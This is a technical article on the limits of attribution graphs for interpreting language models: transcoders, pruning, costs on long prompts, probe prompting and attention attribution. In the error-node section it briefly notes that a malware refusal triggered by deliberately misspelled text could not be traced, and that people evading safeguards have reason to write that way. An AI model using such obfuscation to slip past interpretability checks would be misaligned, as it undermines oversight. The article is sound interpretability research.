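# Limits of attribution graphs: long prompts, chains of thought and features that stay off

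## How an attribution graph is built and what it leaves out

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led a language model to produce one token (a word, part of a word or a special character) of its output. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can follow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in its current form, building on earlier graphs by Dunefsky and colleagues. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight production model of Anthropic, the AI company where both groups worked.

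The graphs in the two papers mostly explain short prompts with short answers. A typical prompt is a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". But people also give language models long documents or have them write pages of reasoning before answering, and sometimes the question is why a model did not give a particular answer. How much researchers can learn from a graph in these cases depends on a few choices they make when building it.

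### Layers, neurons and features

The model gives each token of the text its own vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. A layer usually has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. The attention part moves information between token positions using several attention heads. For each position, a head computes a set of weights, its attention pattern, that determine how much information it brings in from each earlier position. The MLP part handles each position separately and passes its vector through a large collection of neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a logit, or score, for every candidate next token, and turns the scores into probabilities.

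Single neurons are poor units of explanation because they typically respond to many unrelated things. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Interpretability researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that often match concepts a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. They find features by training a second network on the model's activity.

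For attribution graphs, that second network is a transcoder, a sparse substitute for an MLP layer. It takes the same input as the MLP and is trained to produce the same output using features. To get a feature's value on a token, the transcoder takes the dot product of the residual stream and the feature's encoder vector. It keeps the result if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets the value to exactly zero. Each active feature then adds its decoder vector, scaled by its value, to the reconstructed output. Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstruction and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on active features that keeps nearly all features at zero on any given token.

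Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into first-layer features. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less faithful to the model, because if the model really does pass the signal along such a chain, the graph hides it.

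The dictionaries are large but incomplete. The biggest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and reproduced the model's MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 11.5%. The biggest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

### The replacement model and its local version

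Ameisen and colleagues swap a model's MLP layers for the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. When the replacement for the 18-layer model ran on its own, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of test prompts. They kept only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest cases do not inflate the figure. Still, half is too low for a model meant to stand in for another, and small reconstruction errors in early layers grow as later layers process them.

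So for each prompt they build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators (the numbers by which each layer rescales its input), and hold both fixed. At every token position and layer, they also add an error term, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. With these corrections, the local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly.

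The match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. The local version is simpler, however. With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, and the direct effect of one feature on another can be calculated by multiplication.

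### Nodes, edges and the acronym "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues explain the graph with a made-up acronym. They gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with the single token "DAG", which it gave a probability of 99.2%. The graph for this answer has four types of node. The embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the vectors the model starts with, are at the bottom. The output nodes at the top are the likely next tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability but never more than ten. The active features are in between, with one node for each feature at each position where it is active. Error nodes represent the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

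An edge from a source node s to a target node t measures the direct effect of one on the other. When the source is a feature, its weight is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the value of the source feature on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. That strength sums over every route from s to t that runs through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another MLP layer. A feature's input before its threshold is then simply the sum of its incoming edges.

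For example, suppose a "Digital" feature has the value 4 and its connection to a feature that promotes the letter D has strength 0.5, so the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the D feature's other incoming edges are +1.5 and −0.5, its total input is 3, and with a threshold of 1 it is active with the value 3. If the other edges had summed to −1.5, the total would have been 0.5, below the threshold, and the D feature would have stayed at zero.

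In the acronym graph, three main paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for its initial in the right position, which Ameisen and colleagues in effect label "say D_", "say _A" and "say __G", with blanks for the other letters. These lead to features for "DAG" as a whole and to the output. Features that are active in acronyms generally also contribute. The interactive graph in *Circuit Tracing* lists the inputs to one intermediate feature, which promotes "DA". The three largest come from a "Digital" feature (+0.098), an "Analytics" feature (+0.083) and an error node on the letter N (+0.071). A "Group" feature contributes −0.011. The researchers cannot interpret the error node, so even this showcase example is partly unexplained.

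The full graph has far too many nodes and edges to view, so a pruning step removes those with little influence on the output. People then do most of the interpretation by hand. They label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes, and they group similar features into "supernodes". For example, three features for "digital" respond to different spellings and contexts, but they become one box because only the initial D matters on this prompt. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since automated the description and grouping of features, and applied the system to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

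### What the construction leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. In the acronym graph, for instance, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, although the N in the prompt comes from that word. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the attention heads draw their information from, which the frozen patterns would hide. The omission matters little here because the interesting part of the computation lies elsewhere, but they report that in many other cases it made their graphs "essentially useless". When a model repeats a name from earlier in the text, for example, the graph links the earlier name to the answer without explaining how the model picked out that name. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath,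 Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an account of attention patterns to the graphs.

Only active features, those with a value above zero, become nodes. This keeps the graph manageable, because a transcoder has millions of features but at most a few hundred are active at each position. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which applies the graphs to written reasoning, follows the same rule. But inactive features can also matter to the answer. A model may answer a question because something suppressed a feature that would otherwise have made it decline, and the graph has no node for the suppressed feature. Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they already suspect it matters, but much of the method's appeal is that it can reveal mechanisms nobody had guessed.

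Each graph also explains a single output position. "DAG" suits the method because the whole answer fits in one token. An answer of two hundred tokens has two hundred positions, each with its own graph, and the tokens the model has already written become part of the prompt for the next one. To study why an essay reached its conclusion, a researcher has to choose which token to explain before tracing starts, and there may be no single token that determines the conclusion.

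Error nodes are a different sort of omission, because the graph shows them. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so every path traced back to one stops there. In one illustrative graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the tokens of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With per-layer transcoders on the same prompt, 37% traced back to the tokens. The problem is worse on unusual text. When the researchers traced a refusal to write malware, after a request with deliberately scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes and the origin of the refusal was impossible to find. They think it unsurprising that a transcoder does badly on text so unlike its training data. The weakness still matters, because people who want to get around a model's safeguards have reason to write that way.

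### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the local replacement model, so any claim about the original model is a hypothesis until someone tests it there. The usual test is to change a feature in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. Setting a feature to zero is called ablation, and raising or lowering its value is called steering. In the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA", which matched the graph.

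Lindsey and colleagues ran a more demanding test on the question about Dallas. The graph contained an intermediate step, "Texas", between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the Texas features had no effect on the original answer.

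Other results are harder to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly through features for the final digits. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

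For many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues also compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph, summed over all paths, with how much the later feature changed when they ablated the earlier one. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely, was 0.72. Graph influence is therefore a good but imperfect guide to which connections matter.

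The local replacement model did less well in a broader check, in which researchers made the same change in it and in the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded significantly over later layers. The errors were worse for the sizes of the effects than for their directions. Claims about direct links between features in neighbouring layers are therefore better supported than claims about a path through the whole model, unless someone has tested the longer path separately.

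The tests also have limits. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed during their interventions too, so the experiments could not reveal effects that act through changes in those patterns. They usually changed whole groups of features at once and tried several ranges of layers, keeping the one with the largest effect. Their method of applying a change also guarantees that some effects in the layers before the end of the intervention agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to effects on the model's output, which have no such guarantee.

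### How often the graphs succeed

In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They said this share was difficult to quantify precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying, for one model and for prompts they chose. The paper's case studies come from the successful quarter, and they write that even in these cases the published account captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

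When a feature is missing from an attribution graph, it can be hard to tell whether the model did not use that concept or the transcoder has no feature for it. Lindsey and colleagues met this problem when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems they investigated, features for the final word of a line were active before the line began, a sign that the model had planned its rhyme. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model had improvised or the transcoder lacked a feature for the planned word.

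Lindsey and colleagues attribute failures to limits of the method that Ameisen and colleagues describe at length: frozen attention, missing inactive features, error nodes and the complexity of the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues add that features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. A mechanism that the model uses in many situations can therefore look like a different mechanism in each graph.

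Other groups have since rebuilt the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library, built by participants in the company's fellowship programme, that produces graphs for small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate and inspect graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind report in a joint review that EleutherAI wrote its own library and that Goodfire used the method to study how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picks a number larger than a given one. The replications reproduced many of the original findings. For example, Gemma-2-2B also uses Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin.

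Each attribution graph records how a model handled one prompt, so a graph for 57 + 39 does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task split this structure into many separate features for particular combinations of digits. According to the review, graphs also often contain so many error nodes that researchers can't trace the circuits that matter.

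## From a twenty-token prompt to a ten-thousand-token one: size, cost and reading time

The acronym prompt in the last section is a single phrase, and its full graph is already too large to view. Longer prompts make the problem worse. Ameisen and colleagues report close to 100 active features per token for their 18-layer model. At 100 per token, a 20-token prompt, about one sentence, would have roughly 2,000 active features, while a 10,000-token prompt, about the length of a long magazine article, would have roughly a million.

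| | 20 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Feature nodes | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Edges, at most | 2 million | 500 billion |
| Storage at 4 bytes per edge | 8 megabytes | 2 terabytes |
| Backward passes needed | about 2,000 | about 1 million |

These numbers are estimates from arithmetic. The number of nodes grows in proportion to the prompt's length and the number of edges grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt 500 times longer has 500 times as many nodes and 250,000 times as many edges. The edge counts include every pair of nodes once, but the real number would be roughly half that, because a feature can only affect features in later layers and at the same or later positions. Some transcoders have more active features than these estimates assume. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 per token, which would give about 5.5 times as many edges.

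### What it costs to compute the edges

The software finds edges by working backwards from one target node at a time. It takes the target feature's encoder vector, places it where that feature gets its input, and runs a backward pass through the frozen model. The weight of the edge from each earlier feature is that feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the backward-pass result at that point. One pass gives all the edges into one target, and the weights are exact as long as attention and normalisation stay frozen.

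The long prompt needs about a million of these passes, and each pass also processes more text. Suppose a pass over 20 tokens takes a hundredth of a second and the time grows in proportion to length. The short prompt then takes 20 seconds, while the long one takes 5 seconds per pass, or about 58 days. Running many passes in parallel would shorten this, but the total work would still be 250,000 times that of the short prompt.

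Memory is likely to run out first. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the public library that came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and warn that the matrix of edges becomes "prohibitively large" as the input gets longer. Users can limit how many nodes the library traces back from. For short prompts, the requirements are modest. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 for larger models. The library handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, partly by keeping the transcoders' decoder vectors on disk until it needs them, since a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself.

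Studies of many prompts need more computing resources. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, computed graphs for five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from Qwen-3, an open family from Alibaba. They report that their experiments take about one day on a single Nvidia H200 processor with 140 gigabytes of memory, and they recommend 3 terabytes of disk space. They call it the largest study of its kind on open models, but each prompt was only one or two short sentences or a couplet. The 2 terabytes of edges for the 10,000-token prompt would fill the memory of about 14 H200s.

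Training the transcoder takes additional compute, but researchers do it only once per model, however long their prompts are. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, on one Nvidia H100, training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours, and training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present a library for training these transcoders, which they used on Llama-3.2-1B. Their transcoder had 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total, and took 17 hours to train on eight H100s.

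That job also needed a lot of storage. The transcoder learns from recordings of the model's internal activity, which would have taken up about 20 terabytes for 300 million tokens of text. Draye and colleagues compressed them to around 4 terabytes, partly by rounding the values to 8 bits, which introduced an error of 12.5%. They still describe cross-layer transcoders as expensive to train and analyse. Groups without this kind of hardware depend on the few, mostly small models that already have publicly released transcoders.

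### How pruning works

To prune a finished graph, Ameisen and colleagues first turn the edge weights into a matrix, A. They take the absolute value of each weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute values for all edges into the same target, so each node's inputs sum to 1. In the last section's example, the feature that promotes the letter D had inputs of 2, 1.5 and −0.5. Their absolute values sum to 4, so the entries in A are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125.

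Each entry of A describes a single step, but a feature can also influence the output through other features. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, multiplying again gives the three-step paths, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is the influence matrix:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the D feature provides 0.4 of the input to the "DAG" logit and the "Digital" feature provides another 0.1 directly. "Digital" also provides half of the D feature's input, so its total influence on the logit is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3.

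The algorithm then ranks the nodes by their influence on the output logits, giving more weight to more probable tokens, and keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. Next, it recalculates A for the remaining nodes, scores each edge by multiplying its entry in A by the influence of its target, and keeps the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues set both thresholds by hand and describe the choice as arbitrary.

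Because the method uses absolute values, a feature that pushes against the answer can rank as high as one that pushes for it. This helps find active features that suppress others, but it also makes two large effects look important even when they cancel each other out.

With these settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. At those ratios, the graph would keep 200 nodes and 4,000 edges for the 20-token prompt, and 100,000 nodes and a billion edges for the 10,000-token prompt. These figures are only a rough indication, since the ratios depend on the length of the prompt, as Ameisen and colleagues note.

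They also published a series of graphs for a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG". The series shows how completeness falls as more of the graph is pruned. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, with more weight on the inputs of influential nodes. Inputs from error nodes and pruned nodes count as unexplained.

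| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first nodes add the most to completeness. Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises it by 0.12, but going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04. A person can read 55 nodes in a sitting, but that leaves 30% of the weighted inputs unexplained, even for a six-word prompt with a one-token answer.

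Pruning makes a graph easier to read but doesn't reduce the computation, since the algorithm must compute the full graph before it can rank the nodes. For the 10,000-token prompt, that means computing 500 billion edges and then discarding nearly all of them.

### Building only the most influential part

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe an adaptive algorithm that builds only part of the graph. It first runs backward passes from the output logits to measure how much each earlier node contributes to them directly. It then runs backward passes from the most influential of these nodes, updates all the influence scores and picks the next batch. It stops when it has processed a set number of nodes. Nodes it has not processed count as errors, because the graph does not explain what activated them.

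In practice, the cap on feature nodes is in the thousands. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used the Neuronpedia website to generate graphs of Gemma-2-2B with at most 5,000 feature nodes. At 100 active features per token, this cap covers every feature in a prompt of up to 50 tokens, half of them at 100 tokens, and 0.5% at 10,000. Birardi and Paulo report between 600 and 5,000 features in the graph of a short factual prompt, so even short prompts can come close to the cap.

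A cap of this size would make it practical to compute a graph for the long prompt. Expanding 5,000 nodes takes 5,000 backward passes, or about seven hours at the illustrative 5 seconds each, compared with 58 days for the full graph. If the software kept every edge into those nodes, it would store 5 billion weights, or 20 gigabytes.

The 0.5% of nodes would probably account for much more than 0.5% of the influence, since on short prompts a tenth of the nodes typically account for 80% of it. But this concentration may depend on the task. A few thousand nodes might be enough for a question about a long document if the answer is in one sentence, while a judgement about the tone of the whole document could draw on small contributions from thousands of places.

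A greedy search, which always expands the node that currently looks most influential, is poorly suited to the second case. Suppose a feature in the opening paragraph provides half the input to each of 200 later features, and each of those provides 0.1% of the input to the answer. The opening feature then has an influence of 200 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 10%, which would make it one of the most important nodes in the graph. But the search can only detect this influence by expanding the 200 later features, each of which looks negligible. If it reaches its limit on expanded nodes while working through those with a direct influence of 1%, it misses the opening feature's influence.

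Unexpanded nodes count as errors and lower the resulting graph's completeness score, so a reader could at least tell that something was missing, but not that the missing influence comes from a single place. A low score on a long prompt could therefore mean that the computation is spread out, that the search stopped too early or that the transcoder fits the text poorly.

The search also relies on influence scores being a good measure of importance. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating each feature and measuring how much the model's output changed. Influence predicted the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output or its own value. That supports using influence to decide which nodes to expand, but their evaluation prompts were short. Their larger set for comparing graphs had only 260 prompts because generating graphs took a lot of compute.

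### How long a graph takes to read

An experienced person needs about two hours to read the graph of one prompt, according to an estimate that Birardi and Paulo cite from a 2025 video panel with several of the method's developers. If a pruned graph has 200 nodes, that is 36 seconds per node. At the same speed, the 100,000 nodes left after pruning the 10,000-token graph would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. Nobody would read a graph that way, but the estimate shows that faster computers alone would not make long prompts practical.

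Much of the time goes into working out what each feature represents and which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but found that no automated method covered the range of groupings they needed, because the right grouping depends on the prompt. For instance, the three "digital" features grouped together in the acronym graph might need separate labels on another prompt. Hanna and colleagues also describe labelling and grouping features as highly manual.

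Reading slowly does not guarantee correct labels either. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels against every possible problem, and they found many mistakes in those based only on example texts. For instance, they had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They suspect that labels in less structured areas, such as the many kinds of refusal, are worse.

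Deciding in advance what to look for can save time. Hanna and Ameisen wanted to know whether models plan a word before writing it. They used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" over "a" because "accountant" comes next. After reading some of the graphs by hand, they wrote a rule to find planning features in the rest. A feature counted if it was active on the last token and either promoted the planned word or had at least five texts containing that word among the ten that activated it most strongly.

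The rule found much the same features as the manual search. When Hanna and Ameisen ablated these features, models that had answered correctly became worse at choosing "an", though their use of the more common "a" hardly changed. A similar rule for rhyming features was less thorough. It seldom picked wrong features but missed a fair number of the right ones.

This approach could in principle work on a long prompt, since a computer can apply a rule to a million features as easily as to a thousand. But researchers can write the rule only if they already know what kind of feature to expect.

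### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo try to automate the grouping without deciding the answer in advance. Their method, probe prompting, tests how each feature in a graph responds to a few related prompts. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model lists the main concepts, such as "capital" and "Texas", then writes four or five probes about these concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software records which word in each probe activates each feature most strongly.

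Probes can correct a misleading first impression of a feature. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is most active on the word "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", and in each case the word "capital" comes soon afterwards. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the feature promotes the word "capital", and label it "Say (capital)".

Fixed rules then assign each feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, responding to a family of related words, representing a relationship between things, or promoting an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Every assignment follows from a numerical threshold, so a researcher can check why a feature got its role.

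The Dallas graph contained 1,182 features after an initial filter, and the method placed 458 of them in eight supernodes. The resulting graph had a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a hand-annotated version on Neuronpedia that used only 21 features in five supernodes. The automatic version explains more of the computation partly because it includes about 22 times as many features, and a reader has to trust the rules for most of them.

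To test whether the groups corresponded to anything the model uses, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. They suppressed the supernodes for one state, its capital and a city in it, amplified the corresponding supernodes for another state, and checked whether the model then named the second state's capital. With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point, the swap worked 40 times with the automatic supernodes and 38 times with the human ones. It worked 6 times with the features that had the most influence in the graph, regardless of what they represented, and never with randomly chosen features from the same layers.

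The last comparison also matters for pruning, because a high influence score shows that a feature contributes to the output, but not what it contributes. A list of the most influential nodes is therefore a poor substitute for an interpretation. The comparison with human readers is less informative than it looks, because the human labels covered only the Texas side of each swap, and the automatic method supplied the other state's features in both cases.

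Birardi and Paulo then tested the method on all pairs of states and on three other kinds of question. The swap succeeded for 72.8% of pairs of states, 77.8% of pairs of book characters and their authors, 41.7% of products and their companies' founders, and 18.9% of paintings and their painters. The labelled supernodes did better than random features and high-influence features in all four areas. These rates use the best result for each pair, after trying seven combinations of supernodes and searching for a strength that worked. The search over strengths was similar for random features, but they were drawn only three times, so the comparison somewhat favours the supernodes.

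The method takes 14 to 24 minutes on one modest GPU to generate a graph, test the features and form the groups, with no human reader. But Birardi and Paulo tested it only on Gemma-2-2B, using short factual questions in English from four areas, all requiring two steps of recall. They write that they have not tested other tasks, such as dialogue, code or longer chains of reasoning, or measured how much the results depend on the thresholds in their rules.

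It is also unclear how the method would work on a long document. The probes must resemble the original prompt in structure and length but differ in content, which is easy to arrange for a sentence about Dallas. For a 10,000-token contract, someone would have to decide which of its hundreds of concepts to vary, and each probe might be thousands of tokens long. The ADAG system of Arora, Wu and colleagues automates description and grouping in a different way, but it also requires a graph as input.

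### How small a useful graph can be

All of these workarounds assume that a small part of the model's computation is enough to explain its output. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measures how small that part can be in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The nodes in its graphs are the states of the residual stream at each token and layer, rather than transcoder features. The edges are the contributions of attention heads and MLP layers, and the direct connections that carry each state forward.

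Finding the best subgraph of a given size is intractable, so they also use a greedy search. It starts at the last token in the last layer and repeatedly adds the available edge that contributes the largest share of its target's input. They then run the model with all other edges set to zero and compare its predictions with those of the full model. They did this for about 5,000 Wikipedia passages averaging 40 words.

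About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the model's most likely next token. With 1%, the subgraph recovered between 40% and 60% of the probability that the full model spread over possible next tokens. Getting much closer to the full distribution took around ten times as many edges. The edges in the smallest useful subgraphs were mostly in the early layers. Those added as the subgraphs grew were mainly in the later layers and increasingly came from attention heads.

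These results are encouraging for attribution graphs, which usually explain one likely token, but they also suggest that a small graph will leave out much of what determines the alternatives. The required subgraph also tended to be larger when a model was uncertain about the next token (an average correlation of 0.22) or when its most likely token was a rare word. A node cap that works for a confident, common answer may therefore be too low for an uncertain or rare one.

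Kervadec and colleagues ranked edges by size instead of testing each edge's effect, and they acknowledge that this does not directly guarantee that each edge matters. A better search might find even smaller subgraphs. Their edges are much coarser than those in an attribution graph, because a single edge can stand for an entire MLP layer at one token, with all its active features.

Even a tiny fraction of the edges can be a large number on a long prompt. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, Kervadec and colleagues count about 5 million edges for an input of 100 tokens, and 0.1% of those is 5,000. By the same count, an input of 10,000 tokens has about 50 billion edges, and 0.1% of those is 50 million. The necessary fraction may well be smaller on long inputs, where much of the text has little to do with the next token, but passages of 40 words are too short to test this.

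## A multiple-choice question: when the answer depends on attention

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". In the attribution graph, this answer comes mainly from a feature active on the text following "(B)", and there is also a more direct path from the token "B". But the prompt also contains the letters A and C, and the graph doesn't show how the model picked the option with 1945.

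The choice is missing from the graph because the attention patterns are frozen. At the end of the prompt, the model's attention heads drew information from option B and not from the other options. In a separate investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer, but the researchers could only guess how the features affected attention.

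The same gap appears when the model copies a name. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this only to the earlier "Sally". Researchers had already explained this behaviour in tiny models with two attention layers and no MLPs, where induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards from that work.

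This gap matters more in long prompts. If one clause in a 10,000-token contract answers a question, much of the model's work is finding that clause and not a similar one. Some heads seem to specialise in this. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who found a small set of "retrieval heads" that copy a needed token from far back in the text. Masking these heads sharply reduced a model's factual accuracy on long texts, while masking other heads did not. Retrieval heads make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). The true share may be higher, because the original test counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the test can miss heads that fetch a passage for the model to paraphrase or reason about.

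### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues fill part of this gap with a method they call QK attribution. For each pair of positions, an attention head computes a score from the residual stream at the query position, which receives information, and at the key position, which may supply it. If these two vectors are x and y, the score is

score = xᵀ W y

where W is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The formula is bilinear, which means that a sum on either side can be multiplied out into separate terms. Suppose x is a sum of feature directions uᵢ with values aᵢ, and y is a sum of feature directions vⱼ with values bⱼ. Then

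score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

and each term belongs to one feature at the query position and one at the key position. Further terms come from a constant bias and from the part of each vector that the features fail to reproduce.

For example, suppose a "multiple-choice question" feature has the value 2 at the end of the prompt, a "correct answer" feature has the value 3 on "1945", and the head connects them with strength 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the bias on the query side combines with the "correct answer" feature to add 1.5 and everything else adds 0.5, the total is 5. A researcher can sort the terms by size to find the most important pairs.

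The list can be very long. With 100 active features at each position, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, counting each token's attention to itself, so one head has about 2 million terms. A 10,000-token prompt has about 50 million pairs of positions and 500 billion terms per head. Researchers therefore need to know which heads and positions to examine.

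The distance between tokens also complicates the calculation. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key weights according to the tokens' positions, so part of the score depends on information that is not in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues expect their method to extend to such models, but they leave the effect of position for future work. Position probably matters for copying, because if a text names several aunts, the model should usually copy the most recent name.

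### Finding the heads behind an edge

To find the relevant heads, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph, which they call its head loading. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the loading of head h is

a(s) · a(t) · (v(t)ᵀ O V v(s)) · attention(s, t)

where a is a feature's value, v is its direction, and OV is the matrix that determines what the head writes when it reads a given vector. The last factor is the attention weight between the two positions. A large loading means that the head attended to the source and carried over something that matches the target. QK attribution can then explain why that head attended there.

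This formula covers a single attention layer. In a graph built from transcoders, two connected features may be many layers apart, and information can pass through any head or skip attention in each layer between them. With 32 heads per layer, that gives 33 options per layer, or about 1.5 quadrillion paths across ten layers, not counting paths that go through other token positions. A cross-layer transcoder does not solve this problem.

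Kamath and colleagues avoid it by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream at each layer. An SAE is similar to a transcoder, but it reconstructs the same activity it takes as input. Every edge then connects features in neighbouring layers and can pass through only one layer of attention, so there are 32 loadings to calculate for each edge.

The disadvantage is that steps through MLP layers are no longer linear. A transcoder replaces the MLP with features whose connections are fixed, but an SAE only describes the activity before and after the MLP. The edges therefore have to rely on the MLP's gradient, which is its response to very small changes. For example, a neuron might output nothing until its input reaches 1. At an input of 0.9 its gradient is zero, so an attribution would give its inputs no credit, although a slightly larger input would switch it on. Kamath and colleagues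 warn that such attributions may be uninterpretable or apply only to the exact prompt.

They also tried adding features to the output of each attention layer, and replacing attention layers with a kind of transcoder that works across tokens. Both would have avoided the exponential number of paths, but the errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. They therefore gave up linear MLP steps to reduce reconstruction error.

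### What Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copy the name use two rules of thumb at once: attend to any name, and attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. The second rule works only if other heads have already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. They do this when the model processes "Sally", by attending from first names to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." just before them.

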